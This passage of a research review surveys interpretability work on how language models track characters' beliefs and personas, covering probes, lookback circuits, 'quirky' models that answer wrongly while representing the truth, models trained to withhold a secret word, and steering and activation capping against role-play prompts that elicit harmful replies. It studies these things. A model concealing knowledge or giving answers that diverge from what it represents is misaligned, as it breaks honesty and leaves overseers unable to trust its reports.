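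The labels also worked across tasks. With three people in the text, labels estimated from the same task gave 88% accuracy, labels from a task about coloured shapes gave 71%, and random labels gave 31%, which is about chance. However, Feng and Steinhardt found one question-answering task in which the model bound things differently. *Mixing Mechanisms* (2025) studied nine models with 2 to 72 billion parameters and found that retrieval by position works well for entities near the beginning or end of a text but becomes unreliable in the middle, where two other mechanisms give sharper signals.

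### Decoding a character's belief alongside the truth

In *Language Models Represent Beliefs of Self and Others*, Zhu, Zhang and Wang (2024) looked for representations of beliefs in a model's activations. In one of their stories, a barista called Noor fills a pitcher with oat milk, and a coworker swaps it for almond milk. Noor sees the swap in one version but not in the other. The story is followed by a statement, such as "The milk pitcher contains oat milk", which the researchers labelled for whether it is true and for whether Noor would think so. They trained a linear probe on each attention head of Mistral-7B-Instruct, a small chat model, using activations at the last token.

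Probes on many attention heads could classify the statement as true or false. Probes on most heads did no better than guessing when predicting whether Noor believed it, but those on a group of heads in the middle layers were over 80% accurate. Some heads encoded both whether the statement was true and whether Noor believed it.

Noor accepts the statement about almond milk if she saw the swap, and the one about oat milk if she missed it. Her view of a statement therefore depends on the combination of whether she saw the swap and which milk the statement names. A linear probe that could read only these two facts separately would get at most three of the four combinations right, or 75%. The best heads scored higher than this on Noor's view, which suggests that the network had already combined the facts, although the margin is small. The truth of the statement is much easier to get from surface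 cues, since the correct milk in this story is the one mentioned last.

Zhu and colleagues tested whether the model uses this information by steering the heads whose probes performed best. They added a direction that represents "the character thinks this is true, but it is false". The table gives the percentage of questions about a character's belief that each of two chat models answered correctly.

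| Model and steering | Character sees the change | Character misses it | Both versions right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, none | 95 | 33 | 31 |
| Mistral-7B, random direction | 97 | 33 | 32 |
| Mistral-7B, belief direction | 85 | 66 | 58 |
| DeepSeek-7B, none | 73 | 47 | 37 |
| DeepSeek-7B, random direction | 72 | 49 | 40 |
| DeepSeek-7B, belief direction | 63 | 74 | 38 |

Steering improved Mistral, which answered both versions of a story correctly almost twice as often. DeepSeek got more of the false-belief stories right but more of the others wrong, so steering seems mainly to have pushed it towards saying that the character is mistaken. Without steering, Mistral chose the right answer for only 33% of the false-belief stories, which is worse than chance, although a probe could read the character's view from some of its attention heads. Its answers therefore fell short of its competence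 even though no role-play was involved.

The directions partly carried over to other questions. When Zhu and colleagues used them on questions about what a mistaken character would do next, Mistral's accuracy rose from 30% to 40%, while a random direction raised it only to 31%.

These models were small by current standards. *From Black Boxes to Transparent Minds* (2025) later applied the same kind of probe to models that also take in images, and found many attention heads from which it could read the protagonist's view. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, reports evidence that belief representations improve with model size and with training to follow instructions. It also notes that frontier models match people on many tests of reasoning about beliefs, but still fail when researchers make simple changes to the format.

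*Mechanist* (2026) found attention heads in the Pythia models whose removal damages the models' ability to reason about beliefs, and similar heads in OLMo, another model family. In the one-billion-parameter Pythia model, these heads became important during pre-training as that ability appeared. Pythia models are base models, so at least some belief tracking develops before a model is trained to play the Assistant.

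### The lookback mechanism

A probe can show that a belief is present, but not how the network found it. Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced the whole route in Llama-3-70B-Instruct, which has 80 layers. In their stories, two characters each fill a container. For example, Bob fills a bottle with beer, and then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The containers are opaque, so neither knows what the other has poured unless the story says that they can see each other. When someone asks what Carla believes the cup contains, the network goes through roughly these steps:

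1. In layers 20 to 34, the activations at each character and object carry a marker of their order. Bob and the bottle are first, Carla and the cup second. Prakash and colleagues call these markers ordering IDs.
2. In layers 33 to 38, the position of each drink holds the markers of its character and object, along with a marker of its own. "Coffee" is now tied to the second character and the second object.
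3. The question mentions Carla and the cup. By layer 34, their markers have reached the last token, where attention heads match them with the markers stored at "coffee". This match brings back only the information "second drink".
4. The last token holds "second drink" until about layer 52. Between layers 52 and 56, other heads use it to find the second drink and bring back the word "coffee".

Steps 3 and 4 each contain what the researchers call a lookback. The network keeps one copy of a marker beside some stored information and carries another copy forward. When the two copies match, attention retrieves the information.

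The main evidence comes from activation patching. The researchers wrote a second story in which Carla comes first and fills her cup with tea, and asked the same question. They then copied the activation at the last token from the second run into the first. Copying it after layer 56 changed the answer from "coffee" to "tea" in all 80 cases, so by then the activation contained the drink itself. Copying it between layers 34 and 52 changed the answer to "beer", which neither run gives on its own. This is the expected answer if the copied activation means "first drink", because beer is the first drink in the original story. A surface association between Carla and a drink would hardly produce it.

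Some stories add a sentence such as "Bob can observe Carla's actions", after which Bob should know about the coffee. To test how this sentence takes effect, Prakash and colleagues patched in activations from a story in which one character could see the other. Patching only the sentence in layers 10 to 23 changed the answer, as did patching only the later tokens after layer 31. Between those ranges, the answer changed only when they patched both. Another lookback would explain this, because replacing one copy of a marker without the other breaks the match. They suspect that this lookback retrieves the ordering ID of the character being observed, but their evidence is preliminary.

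No part of this procedure is specific to Carla. The character is an input to it, much as a name is an input to a search. The researchers drew names from a list of 103, and if Carla came first, she would get the marker that Bob has here. The titles of *Belief-reality separation lives in routing over a shared value slot* (2026) and *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) describe something similar, a shared place for values and a common mechanism that selects among them.

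However, the stories are very simple. Nobody changes what is in a container after filling it, so a character may not know the contents but is never wrong about them. The prompt also includes the rules for when a character forms a belief and an instruction to answer "unknown" when the character has none. To study false beliefs, the researchers used the collection that includes the story about Noor. They found similar steps in similar layers but couldn't repeat every experiment, and they call this evidence preliminary too. They analysed only questions that the model answered correctly, so the results don't show what happens when it fails.

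Post-training affects performance on these stories. When the story specified who could see whom, the base version of Qwen2.5-14B answered 43% of questions correctly and the chat version 91%. The chat version may have better machinery for tracking beliefs, or it may just follow the long instructions better.

### Alice's answers and Bob's errors

Carla never speaks in these stories. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, studied something closer to a persona. They fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained "Alice" and to make systematic errors when it contained "Bob". They fine-tuned each of eight base models, with 410 million to 12 billion parameters, separately on each of 12 sets of questions, which gave 96 models.

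In the addition set, Bob accepts a sum if its first digit is one too high. Given "23 + 45 = 78", the model should write "False" for Alice and "True" for Bob, since the correct sum is 68. If the network computes the correct answer only for Alice, a probe should be unable to detect that answer when Bob is answering.

Mallen and colleagues considered three possibilities. The activations might contain only the current character's knowledge, they might always contain every character's knowledge, or they might always contain the truth, which the network then adjusts to fit the character. Only the first would allow for fully owned knowledge, but it is also consistent with a gate that stops a shared computation.

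The researchers trained linear probes to predict the correct answer in Alice's prompts, then used them in Bob's without further training. They scored each probe by the chance that it rates a random true statement above a random false one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89% of the gap between a probe that follows Bob's errors and one that follows the truth in Alice's prompts. In a harder test, they trained probes only on Alice's easy questions and used them on Bob's hard ones. The best probe scored 0.79, which recovers 75% of the gap between 0.53 for following Bob and 0.87 for the truthful probe. Results varied by subject, and on hard questions the same method recovered 88% of the gap for multiplication but 49% for subtraction.

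One weakness of the arithmetic questions as evidence is that Bob's error depends on the right answer. Computing 68 first would help the network recognise 78 as the correct sum with its first digit raised by one. In other sets of questions, Bob's rule doesn't require the right answer. He says a city is in the Northern Hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich, and he judges whether one sentence contradicts another by looking for words such as "not". Probes moved from Alice to Bob still recovered 91% of the gap for cities and 98% for sentences, so the network apparently works out the right answer even when Bob's rule doesn't use it.

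The results also depend on which layer is probed. In middle layers, probes trained on Alice kept tracking the truth when Bob was answering, but in later layers they sometimes matched Bob's wrong answer. This fits the kind of gating in which the answer is present but not expressed. Even in the last layer, a probe trained on correct labels could read the truth almost as well in Bob's prompts as in Alice's. Probes trained on Bob's answers didn't simply switch to Alice's when applied to her prompts, so both answers may be available at once.

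However, Bob is a very artificial character, a name attached to a fixed rule for making errors, and a character that a network learned from millions of pages might work differently. The fine-tuning also taught the models the correct answers for Alice, which may have strengthened the signal that the probes found. Most of the experiments trained only a small set of added weights, which could have made Bob a superficial change to an otherwise truthful model. But when the researchers retrained all the weights, the best method still recovered 69% of the gap on Bob's hard questions, compared with 76% with the small set.

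Other researchers have looked for information that a model withholds. In *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025) trained a model to describe a secret word without ever writing it. The word appeared in neither the training data nor the prompt. They recovered it from the activations using sparse autoencoders and the logit lens, which applies the network's final matrix to earlier layers to see which words they favour. Questioning the model without examining its activations also worked. *Split Personality Training* (2026) instead trains a second persona within the model to report what the model knows. If this persona can state what the first one withholds, both have access to that information.

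### Can a probe find an answer that the model never uses?

A probe learns from labelled examples, so it may detect something that only correlates with the right answer, or it may compute part of the answer itself. In the quirky models, even some random directions separated true from false statements fairly well once the researchers used labels to choose which end meant "true". A high score alone is therefore weak evidence that the network represents truth.

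Testing a probe under new conditions helps because a superficial cue is less likely to carry over. Mallen and colleagues rewrote their prompts for Mistral 7B in ten or more styles. Average recovery across all methods on Bob's hard questions fell from 63% to 41%. Most of that loss came from methods that learn without labels, whose recovery dropped to about zero. The best method with labels fell only from 87% to 83%.

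Questions about what one character thinks another thinks often have the same answer as a simpler question, such as where the object really is, so a correct answer may come from a shortcut. *Beyond Belief Nesting* (2026), a study of Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3-32B, separates out the questions that no such shortcut answers correctly. It also blocks attention from the question to one paragraph at a time and measures how much less likely the model's original answer becomes. If blocking attention to the paragraph in which Tom moves the key makes no difference, the answer can't have depended on reading that event directly from that paragraph.

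Whether the network uses what a probe reads is a causal question. Mallen and colleagues tested it by reflecting activations across their average along a probe's direction $w$, here a vector of length 1:

$$h' = h - 2\big((h - \mu) \cdot w\big)\, w.$$

This turns an activation that the probe scores as "true" into one that it scores as equally "false". Directions that ran from the average activation for false statements to the average for true ones changed the model's answers far more than directions from ordinary classifiers. But the effect was fairly small in the middle layers, where these directions carried over best from Alice to Bob. The researchers suggest that later layers may cope badly with disturbed activations. It is also possible that the model makes little use of the truth at that depth. Either way, this is much weaker causal evidence than the lookback experiments provide, where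 patching changed the model's answer to "beer", as predicted.

For simple questions, then, there is fairly good evidence that characters can share knowledge of the right answer even when one of them gives a wrong one. This doesn't show that the network also carries out several steps of reasoning while a character answers wrongly, because the quirky models only had to judge an answer that someone had already proposed. A network can check that 8 solves 4x − 7 = 2x + 9 by putting 8 into both sides and getting 25 each time, but to find 8 it has to collect the terms and then divide.

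Written reasoning makes the difference larger, because each step becomes input for the next. If the villain writes 2x = 12 where the correct line is 2x = 16, the false 12 can affect every later token. To still represent the correct answer, 8, the network would have to continue the correct derivation without writing it down. None of these experiments tested whether it does. A full test of a character's competence would have to look for both the unwritten 16 and the 8, and use patching to check that the 16 leads to the 8.

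## Feature comparisons between the Assistant and other characters

Probes find only what researchers chose in advance to look for, such as whether a sum is correct. Researchers can instead have a model answer one message as several different characters, then use a sparse autoencoder to compare which of tens of thousands of features are active for each. This may reveal components nobody thought to look for. A feature that two characters share is only a hint that they share machinery, since a circuit involves many features.

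*Many Are My Names* (Danilov, Nourbakhsh and colleagues, 2026) studies Gemma-3-4B-IT, a small chat model from Google with 34 layers. It compares features between the default Assistant, four roleplay personas and the characters in stories that the model wrote. The personas are Jamy, a janitor at a CD store; Jane, an English teacher; an assembly robot in a factory; and Poppy, a dog. A single sentence, such as "You are a dog named Poppy", sets up each persona.

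### How the researchers selected features

Danilov and colleagues rewrote 100 everyday messages to express each of 25 emotions, which the user felt towards the speaker, towards himself or towards someone else. This gave 7,500 messages for the Assistant and 30,000 for the four personas. They also asked for 5,000 stories in which a character expresses an emotion. Each of the 42,500 samples included 50 tokens of the model's output.

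The researchers recorded the active features at layers 9, 17 and 22, looking only at the tokens between the user's message and the reply and at the words "you" and "I". Between 11,755 and 31,357 features were active on these tokens, depending on the layer. The researchers first dropped features that were active in too few samples, then those that were about equally active for the Assistant, each persona and the stories, because these could not tell the speakers apart. Finally, they reworded the instructions, for example from "You are" to "Respond as", and dropped any feature on the tokens between turns if it had only tracked the wording.

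The researchers then tested the surviving features by steering. While the model answered 12 prompts, they added or subtracted each feature's direction at twice its highest recorded activation. Four prompts asked about the Assistant's identity, four assigned new roles and four asked for stories. Three samples per prompt in each direction gave 72 texts per feature, and another language model, acting as judge, described what had changed. The researchers kept a feature only if its effect appeared in at least 10 of 12 texts in two or more of the six combinations of prompt type and direction. On a sample of 191 texts, the judge's verdicts matched a person's about 92% of the time. Fewer than 1% of the originally active features remained at each layer.

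### What the five speakers have in common

In this study, a feature counts as present for a speaker if its average activation for that speaker is at least half its highest average for any speaker. Danilov and colleagues repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B using other researchers' autoencoders, which have twice as many features.

| Selected features | Gemma, layer 9 | Gemma, layer 17 | Gemma, layer 22 | Llama, layer 7 | Llama, layer 15 | Llama, layer 23 |
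|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 108 | 225 | 196 | 274 | 314 | 417 |
| Present for all four personas | 34 | 30 | 12 | 57 | 38 | 22 |
| Present for the personas and the Assistant | 24 | 20 | 9 | 45 | 17 | 10 |

In Gemma, the features common to all five speakers fall from 22% of the selected features at layer 9 to under 5% at layer 22. Two kinds of feature account for most of the divergence. Tone features change the style of the text, for instance by making it gritty or childlike, and their number rises from 5 at layer 9 to 48 at layer 17. Concept features bring in a subject such as teaching or machinery, and their number rises from 2 at layer 9 to 24 at layer 17 and 42 at layer 22. By layer 17, Jamy's features include "hard work", Jane's include "teacher" and Poppy's include "young child".

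Some of this decline may come from the autoencoders. Researchers train a separate one for each layer, and the selected features have narrower effects in later layers. If one broad feature at layer 9 corresponds to several narrow ones at layer 22, the speakers will seem less similar at layer 22 even where the network still processes them similarly.

Most of the features that distinguish the speakers also work when someone else is speaking. At layers 17 and 22, 94% of the tone features had a consistent effect on the Assistant, as did 92% of the concept features at layer 17 and 71% at layer 22. When the researchers added the "childlike" feature, the Assistant introduced itself as "a really big helper", and an elven archivist called her library bigger than a hundred mountains. So the later layers can use "childlike" whoever is speaking. Most of these features seem to be gated rather than owned.

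However, steering a model strongly in almost any direction changes its text. Danilov and colleagues also steered with 50 random directions at each layer, and 72%, 60% and 40% of them, depending on the layer, passed the same consistency test. Most of these had no coherent effect across the different types of prompt, whereas about three quarters of the selected features had one. The transfer figures are therefore weaker evidence than they look, but chance is a less likely explanation for the kind of effect that transfers.

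### The Assistant inside the personas

A small group of features (eight at layer 9, five at layer 17 and two at layer 22) made other speakers behave like the Assistant. Some gave those speakers the Assistant's habits, such as offering help or asking whether the user has questions. Others made them describe themselves as an AI. None of the random directions had either effect.

Features associated with the Assistant are often active while the model plays other characters. Features for the Assistant's habits were active, on average, in 82% of the Assistant's samples and 57% of the other personas' samples. A feature that makes the speaker validate the user's feelings was active in at least 99.5% of samples for each of the five speakers. An early feature for being an artificial system was active in 47% to 99% of samples, depending on the persona. Danilov and colleagues conclude that a persona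 keeps a core associated with the Assistant and adds its own style and subject matter. This agrees with Beckmann and Butlin's suggestion that many characters are shallow roles on top of a more stable persona.

The evidence about habits has another possible explanation. The validation feature may just represent comforting someone, which the Assistant does a lot. Nearly every message in the study came from an emotional user, and a kind janitor would comfort a stressed customer too. But this doesn't explain why a feature for being an AI is active while the model speaks as a dog.

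Story characters mostly lacked this core. Apart from the early feature for being artificial, the habit and identity features were active in at most 2.2% of Gemma's stories. This is weak evidence, because the user who asked for a story expressed no emotion and so gave no reason to offer comfort. Steering gives somewhat better evidence, since most of the habit features changed the personas but not the story characters. The later identity features did affect story characters in Gemma, but no habit or identity feature did in Llama.

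### Immersive Simulation Mode

Two features at layer 9 in Gemma distinguish the Assistant describing a character from the model writing as that character. Danilov and colleagues consider both part of what they call Immersive Simulation Mode. The first seems to start the role-play. It was active in 8% of the Assistant's samples, at least 91% of each persona's samples and all of the requested stories, but in only 21% of the stories that the model was given to continue. The second stays active through stretches of a character's speech. It was active in 4% of the Assistant's samples, all the stories and nearly all samples for three of the personas. It was active in only 45% of samples for Jane, the persona most like the Assistant in tone and subject matter.

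Adding the second feature made the text more literary. Subtracting it brought back the Assistant's usual manner, and the response to a request for a story about a robot began with "Okay, here's a short story". The researchers also measured movement along a line in activation space from the Assistant to the personas, similar to the "Assistant Axis" other researchers had described. Adding either feature moved the activations further towards the personas than that feature's direction alone would predict.

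The mode can switch on even when the user hasn't asked for roleplay. In Gemma, the second feature was active in 23% of the Assistant's samples for one kind of stressed message and 16% for one kind of angry message, and some of the replies contained stage directions. Llama has a similar feature at layer 15, but it was never active for the Assistant in single replies. In a small follow-up with 12 emotional and 12 neutral conversations, Gemma entered the mode immediately in the emotional ones, while Llama reached the level of its roleplay personas by the fourth turn. Neither model entered the mode in the neutral conversations.

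This is the study's clearest sign of a gate, but the gate is only known to control how the model speaks. The study didn't give the immersed characters any problems to solve, so the results don't show whether a network writing as a child also stops doing algebra.

### What the selection leaves out

If the Assistant, the physicist and the child all used one feature to collect the terms of an equation, that feature would be equally active for all of them, and the filter for evenly active features would remove it. Danilov and colleagues measured evenness by normalised entropy. With $p_i$ as each category's share of a feature's total activity, the usual formula for six categories (the Assistant, the four personas and the stories) is

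$$H = -\frac{1}{\ln 6}\sum_{i=1}^{6} p_i \ln p_i .$$

$H$ is 1 if a feature is equally active everywhere, and the researchers discarded features with $H$ above 0.95. If a feature is active in every sample from all five speakers, this filter keeps it when it is active in none of the stories ($H$ is about 0.90) but removes it when it is active in 20% of them ($H$ is about 0.955). The filter therefore removes many features that the speakers share, which creates part of the contrast between speakers and story characters.

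The choice of messages makes the problem worse. They were about broken luggage, surprise parties and yoga mats, so a feature for algebra would hardly ever have been active, and the filter for rare features would have removed it. Even if it had passed the filter, steering with it might not visibly change how an elf introduces herself. The counts of 24, 20 and 9 common features therefore measure how much the speakers overlap within a set of features that the researchers selected to find differences, not how much of the network the speakers share.

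The study also lacks a systematic test of removing features. In a preliminary check, Danilov and colleagues found that removing one feature rarely changed the behaviour they had linked to it, perhaps because other features carried the same information. They relied instead on steering, which shows the effects a direction can have but not whether any speaker's behaviour depends on it.

### Where in the network characters diverge

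In *Localizing Persona Representations in LLMs*, Cintas, Rateike and colleagues (2025) studied three 32-layer chat models and 14 personas defined by political views, ethical theories and personality traits. For each persona, they compared the last-token activations for 300 statements that fit it with those for 300 that didn't. The two groups were furthest apart in layers 20 to 31. At first, this seems to suggest that a character's influence begins only in the last few layers. If so, a model could finish most of an algebra problem before it mattered which character was speaking.

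Raw distances exaggerate the change, because activation vectors tend to grow longer as each layer adds to the residual stream. For agreeableness in Llama-3-8B, the distance rose from 0.4 at layer 1 to 27.6 at layer 31. The silhouette score, which doesn't depend on overall scale, rose only from 0.50 to 0.79. So the statements were already fairly distinct at layer 1, presumably because they used different words.

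Cintas and colleagues also looked for overlap among the 4,096 numbers in Llama's last layer. Of these numbers, 17.55% stood out for all five ethical theories, 9.42% for all four political personas, and 7.62% for all five personality traits. Because of superposition, this overlap is weak evidence that the personas have features in common. The models read the statements but never spoke as a conservative or a utilitarian. The researchers also say that their methods find correlations, not causes.

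Other studies find signs of a character in earlier layers. *DPN-LE* (2026) reports that opposite personality traits begin to separate at layer 12 of Llama-3-8B and that the gap widens with depth. This agrees with Cintas and colleagues, who found the clearest separation at the end of the same model. *Beyond Static Personas* (2026) finds that persona-related neurons are most concentrated in the middle layers. In *PersonaManifold* (2026), which used about 2,000 personas, the layer that captured them best was between 12 and 16 in all three models. *Steering at the Source* (2026) finds a sharp change in persona directions at layer 14 of Llama-3.1-8B and layer 20 of Qwen2.5-7B.

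The immersion features in Gemma appear even earlier, about a quarter of the way through the layers. Information about the character therefore reaches the residual stream early enough to affect much of the later computation, though this doesn't show whether it affects the algebra.

### Emotions that belong to whoever is speaking

*Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) gives better evidence that the Assistant and other characters use the same representations. The researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 1,200 short stories for each of 171 emotion words. To get a vector for each emotion, they averaged the activations on its stories and subtracted the average across all emotions. The vectors came from stories about invented characters, but they also influenced the Assistant's choices. The researchers asked the Assistant to choose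 between activities and rated the activities on a scale like the one used in chess. Adding the "blissful" vector to some activities raised their ratings by 212 points on average, and adding the "hostile" vector lowered them by 303.

Sofroniew and colleagues then used dialogues in which the user and the Assistant had different emotions. The vector for the Assistant's emotion during its own turn was very similar to the vector for the user's emotion during the user's turn. The vectors for the emotion of the party not speaking also resembled each other, but were nearly at right angles to those for the speaker. The same pattern appeared when generic characters replaced the user and the Assistant. The network seems to have one representation for the current speaker and another for the other party, and any character can fill either role. This resembles the markers that Prakash and colleagues found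 in stories about beliefs, which depended on a character's place in the order rather than on its name.

The researchers also looked for a lasting representation of one character's mood. A classifier identified emotions in new dialogues with 39% to 83% accuracy, compared with 7% for guessing. But the ordinary documents that activated it most had little emotional content, and the researchers found no convincing sign of a component that holds the Assistant's mood at every token. The network could still store this information in another form and retrieve it through attention.

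*World Properties without World Models* (2026) challenges part of this work. It shows that averages of fixed word vectors, which don't change with context, can also identify the emotion in a story, even when the writer had to avoid naming it. Reading an emotion from activations is therefore weak evidence that a model represents more than word associations. The objection doesn't apply to the steering results, or to tests in which Sofroniew and colleagues changed only a number, such as the dose of a painkiller the user had taken.

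These findings are compatible with the gap between the Assistant and story characters in Gemma. Danilov and colleagues' selection would have excluded any emotion feature that was equally active for the Assistant, the personas and the stories, so story characters can lack the Assistant's habits and still share its representation of fear.

### From the base model to the Assistant

Researchers also look for reuse by comparing a model before and after post-training. They train a sparse autoencoder on the base model and insert it into the chat model, so that later layers receive its reconstruction instead of the real activation. If the chat model relies on many new features, the reconstruction should lose them and the chat model's predictions should get much worse.

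Autoencoders trained on a base model usually reconstruct the chat model's activations only slightly worse than autoencoders trained on the chat model itself. *Gemma Scope* (2024) compared the two on 1,024 replies from the chat version of Gemma 2 9B and found that the base model's autoencoders raised the loss only slightly more than the chat model's. *Applying sparse autoencoders to unlearn knowledge in language models* (2024) used a smaller Gemma and found that the same autoencoder added 0.863 to the base model's loss and 0.886 to the chat model's. That comparison used web text, however, where any new features for the Assistant would rarely be active.

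*DLM-Scope* (2026) found similar transfer in Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which fills in hidden words instead of writing from left to right. Autoencoders trained on the base version worked well at five of the six layers tested, but not at the deepest. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) relied on this kind of transfer to find a "toxic persona" feature in later versions of GPT-4o with an autoencoder trained on its base model.

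Average loss can stay low even when an autoencoder misses features specific to the Assistant, because most words are easy to predict without them. *Gemma Scope* suggests that post-training mainly changes the weight of old features and also adds some new ones that matter little for predicting the next word. *Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) makes a more specific comparison, between autoencoders from a base model and the same autoencoders trained further on conversations. The loss hardly differed, but the retrained version reproduced the direction linked to refusing requests to within about 11°, while the original was off by about 31°. The older features thus fit less well for refusal, which is a typical behaviour of the Assistant.

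Marks and colleagues cite the transfer results as support for the persona selection model, but caution that features the network reuses from pre-training may be easier to interpret than features it learns from scratch in post-training. Researchers would then find mostly reused features even if post-training had also created new ones. For example, if heavy training gave the Assistant its own components for long proofs, an autoencoder from the base model would have no feature for them and might leave them in its reconstruction error. This method is therefore most likely to miss skills learned late in training, which are the ones the Assistant is most likely to own.

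## Steering experiments that change traits and measure skill

Steering experiments test whether a model keeps a skill when its character changes. Feature comparisons can't show this, although they can show that two characters have a component in common. Researchers steer a model towards a trait, such as cruelty or extraversion, and give it the same exam with and without steering. If characters share the machinery that the exam requires, the model's scores should stay about the same while its manner changes.

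The results conflict. In one study, knowledge scores barely changed even when steering had reduced the model's prose to gibberish. In another, reasoning got worse under all ten personalities tested. Much of this disagreement probably comes from differences in how strongly the researchers steered, where in the model they did it, and what kind of answer the test required.

### Computing and applying a trait direction

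Most of these studies follow a recipe from *Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025). Researchers write five pairs of system prompts, which are instructions that a model receives before the conversation starts. One prompt in each pair asks for the trait and the other discourages it. The model answers 20 questions under each of the ten prompts, which gives 200 responses. The direction for trait $t$ at layer $\ell$ is the difference between two averages, which Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, write as

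$$v_{t,\ell} = \frac{1}{|D_t^+|}\sum_{x \in D_t^+} h_\ell(x) \; - \; \frac{1}{|D_t^-|}\sum_{x \in D_t^-} h_\ell(x).$$

Here $D_t^+$ contains the responses that show the trait, $D_t^-$ contains those that don't, and $h_\ell(x)$ is the average residual-stream activation at layer $\ell$ over the tokens of response $x$. Steering at that layer with strength $\alpha = 1$ moves each activation by the full average difference between, say, cruel and kind responses. Steering with $\alpha = 2.5$ moves it two and a half times as far, which may take it well outside the range that ordinary text produces.

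Anything that differs consistently between the two sets of responses ends up in the direction. If researchers computed a "ten-year-old" direction from answers to algebra problems, it would capture wrong answers as well as short words. The questions in these studies mostly ask for advice or opinions. To elicit evil, for example, Zeng and colleagues ask what to do with a neighbour's lost wallet. Directions computed from such questions should contain little about algebra, so a fall in an algebra score would have to come from the trait's influence on other components or from damage to the network.

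Steering moves some traits more than others. Zeng and colleagues tried 53 traits in two open models, Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b. Steering raised sycophancy and exaggeration a great deal. But both models already scored high on all nine task-related traits, such as being resourceful or goal-oriented, and steering at full strength raised those scores by an average of only 3.8 and 2.4 points out of 100. Steering experiments therefore mostly compare the Assistant with characters that are less like it.

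The evil trait was an exception in gpt-oss-20b because the model refused to write the evil examples, so the recipe gave no direction. A direction from a fine-tuned version of the model still worked in the original. So a model can have a usable direction for a character it won't play on request, as we would expect if training had restricted access to the character instead of removing it.

### Holding a model near the Assistant

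In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) applied the same kind of subtraction to whole characters. They had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, with 1,200 responses for each role. They then subtracted the average activation across roles from the average for the default Assistant. The resulting direction, the Assistant Axis, measures how closely the current character resembles the Assistant.

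Between 4 and 19 dimensions, depending on the model, accounted for 70% of the variation among roles. This supports Beckmann and Butlin's proposal that a few coordinates describe a character's general disposition. But on ordinary chat replies, the dimensions of this persona space accounted for only 19% to 34% of the variation in activations. The rest presumably includes variation in the subject and grammar of the reply, so much of a network's computation on a problem could take place outside persona space.

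When Lu and colleagues steered models away from the Assistant, the models took on their roles more fully. Qwen3-32B, playing an economist, normally replied that Alibaba had developed it when asked where it came from. After steering, it claimed to have been born in São Paulo. The researchers measured only identity and harmfulness in this condition, so we don't know how well the steered model does mathematics in this role. They note that output quality fell when they steered strongly.

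They did measure skill for a gentler method called activation capping, which sets a minimum value along the axis. If $v$ is the axis, scaled to length 1, and $\tau$ is the minimum, the update is

$$h \leftarrow h - v \, \min(h \cdot v - \tau, \; 0).$$

If $\tau$ is 5 and an activation extends 3 units along the axis, the cap raises it to 5. An activation that extends 7 units stays the same. Lu and colleagues applied the cap in layers 46 to 53 of 64 in Qwen3-32B, and in layers 56 to 71 of 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

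The cap reduced harmful replies by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that cast the model as a character likely to comply with harmful requests, though Anthropic's summary of the paper gives roughly 50%. The researchers also tested the models on 541 instruction-following tasks from IFEval, 1,400 multiple-choice questions on academic knowledge from MMLU-Pro, 1,000 mathematics problems from GSM8K and 171 emotional intelligence items from EQ-Bench. They report no loss of performance at the best setting and slight gains on some tests at other settings.

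That result is somewhat biased in the cap's favour, because Lu and colleagues used the same four tests to choose the layers and the minimum. They added up the changes across tests, so a gain on one could offset a loss on another. Skill might also survive for a simpler reason. Lu and colleagues found that technical questions and well-defined tasks keep a model near the Assistant end of the axis, where the cap does little. The GSM8K scores may therefore show only that the cap seldom interferes with the Assistant while it does mathematics. To learn whether the ghost or the economist shares the Assistant's skill, someone would have to steer a model towards those characters and then test it.

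Anthropic warns that constantly steering a model towards the Assistant also risks hurting its capabilities, which is why the researchers developed the cap. A less capable character taking over can hardly explain such a loss. The benchmark results may not hold outside English. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (2026) finds that minimum values calibrated in English don't transfer to other languages. The cap would alter even ordinary replies in a language whose default activations lie below the English minimum.

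### Three attention heads that control manner

*Steering at the Source* comes closer to the test we need. Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues steered two small chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B, towards six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating (inventing facts when unsure), humorous, passionate and "loser" (a defeatist who expects every effort to fail). Another language model scored each response from 0 to 100 for the trait and for coherence. The table shows Qwen's answers to a question about recycling, with a system prompt that already asked it to be funny.

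| Steering strength $\alpha$ | Humour | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 87.9 | 78.3 |
| 1.0 | 91.2 | 45.6 |
| 1.5 | 86.9 | 10.7 |
| 2.0 | 68.8 | 2.2 |
| 2.5 | 55.9 | 0.3 |

At the highest steering strength, much of the answer is the word "like" repeated. But even at strengths where the text no longer made sense, scores on MMLU, an older multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell by no more than 0.5% for every persona except hallucination.

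The MMLU scores are weaker evidence for shared knowledge than they first appear, because a model can answer a multiple-choice question with a single letter. Izawa and colleagues steered only the response tokens, and if they did the same for MMLU, the network processed the question and the options without steering. They also added the direction at only one layer, which was layer 20 for most traits in Qwen, so it couldn't disturb facts that earlier layers had already retrieved. The scores therefore show that the knowledge survives late, brief steering, but they don't show that a comedian persona would use it throughout a long answer.

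The hallucination persona is an exception because it is the only one of the six defined by how it handles facts. A direction that favours confident invention might well keep a known answer out of the output, which would be a form of gating. But in Qwen, the researchers steered this trait at layer 16 instead of layer 20, so the steering may also have disturbed more of the retrieval. The difference in layers can't explain any loss in Llama, where they steered all six traits at layer 16.

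Izawa and colleagues then looked for the source of these traits. An attention block's output is the sum of what its heads add, so a trait direction computed from that output also splits into one part per head. If $u_i$ is the part from head $i$, the researchers score the head by

$$s_i = u_i \cdot \sum_j u_j.$$

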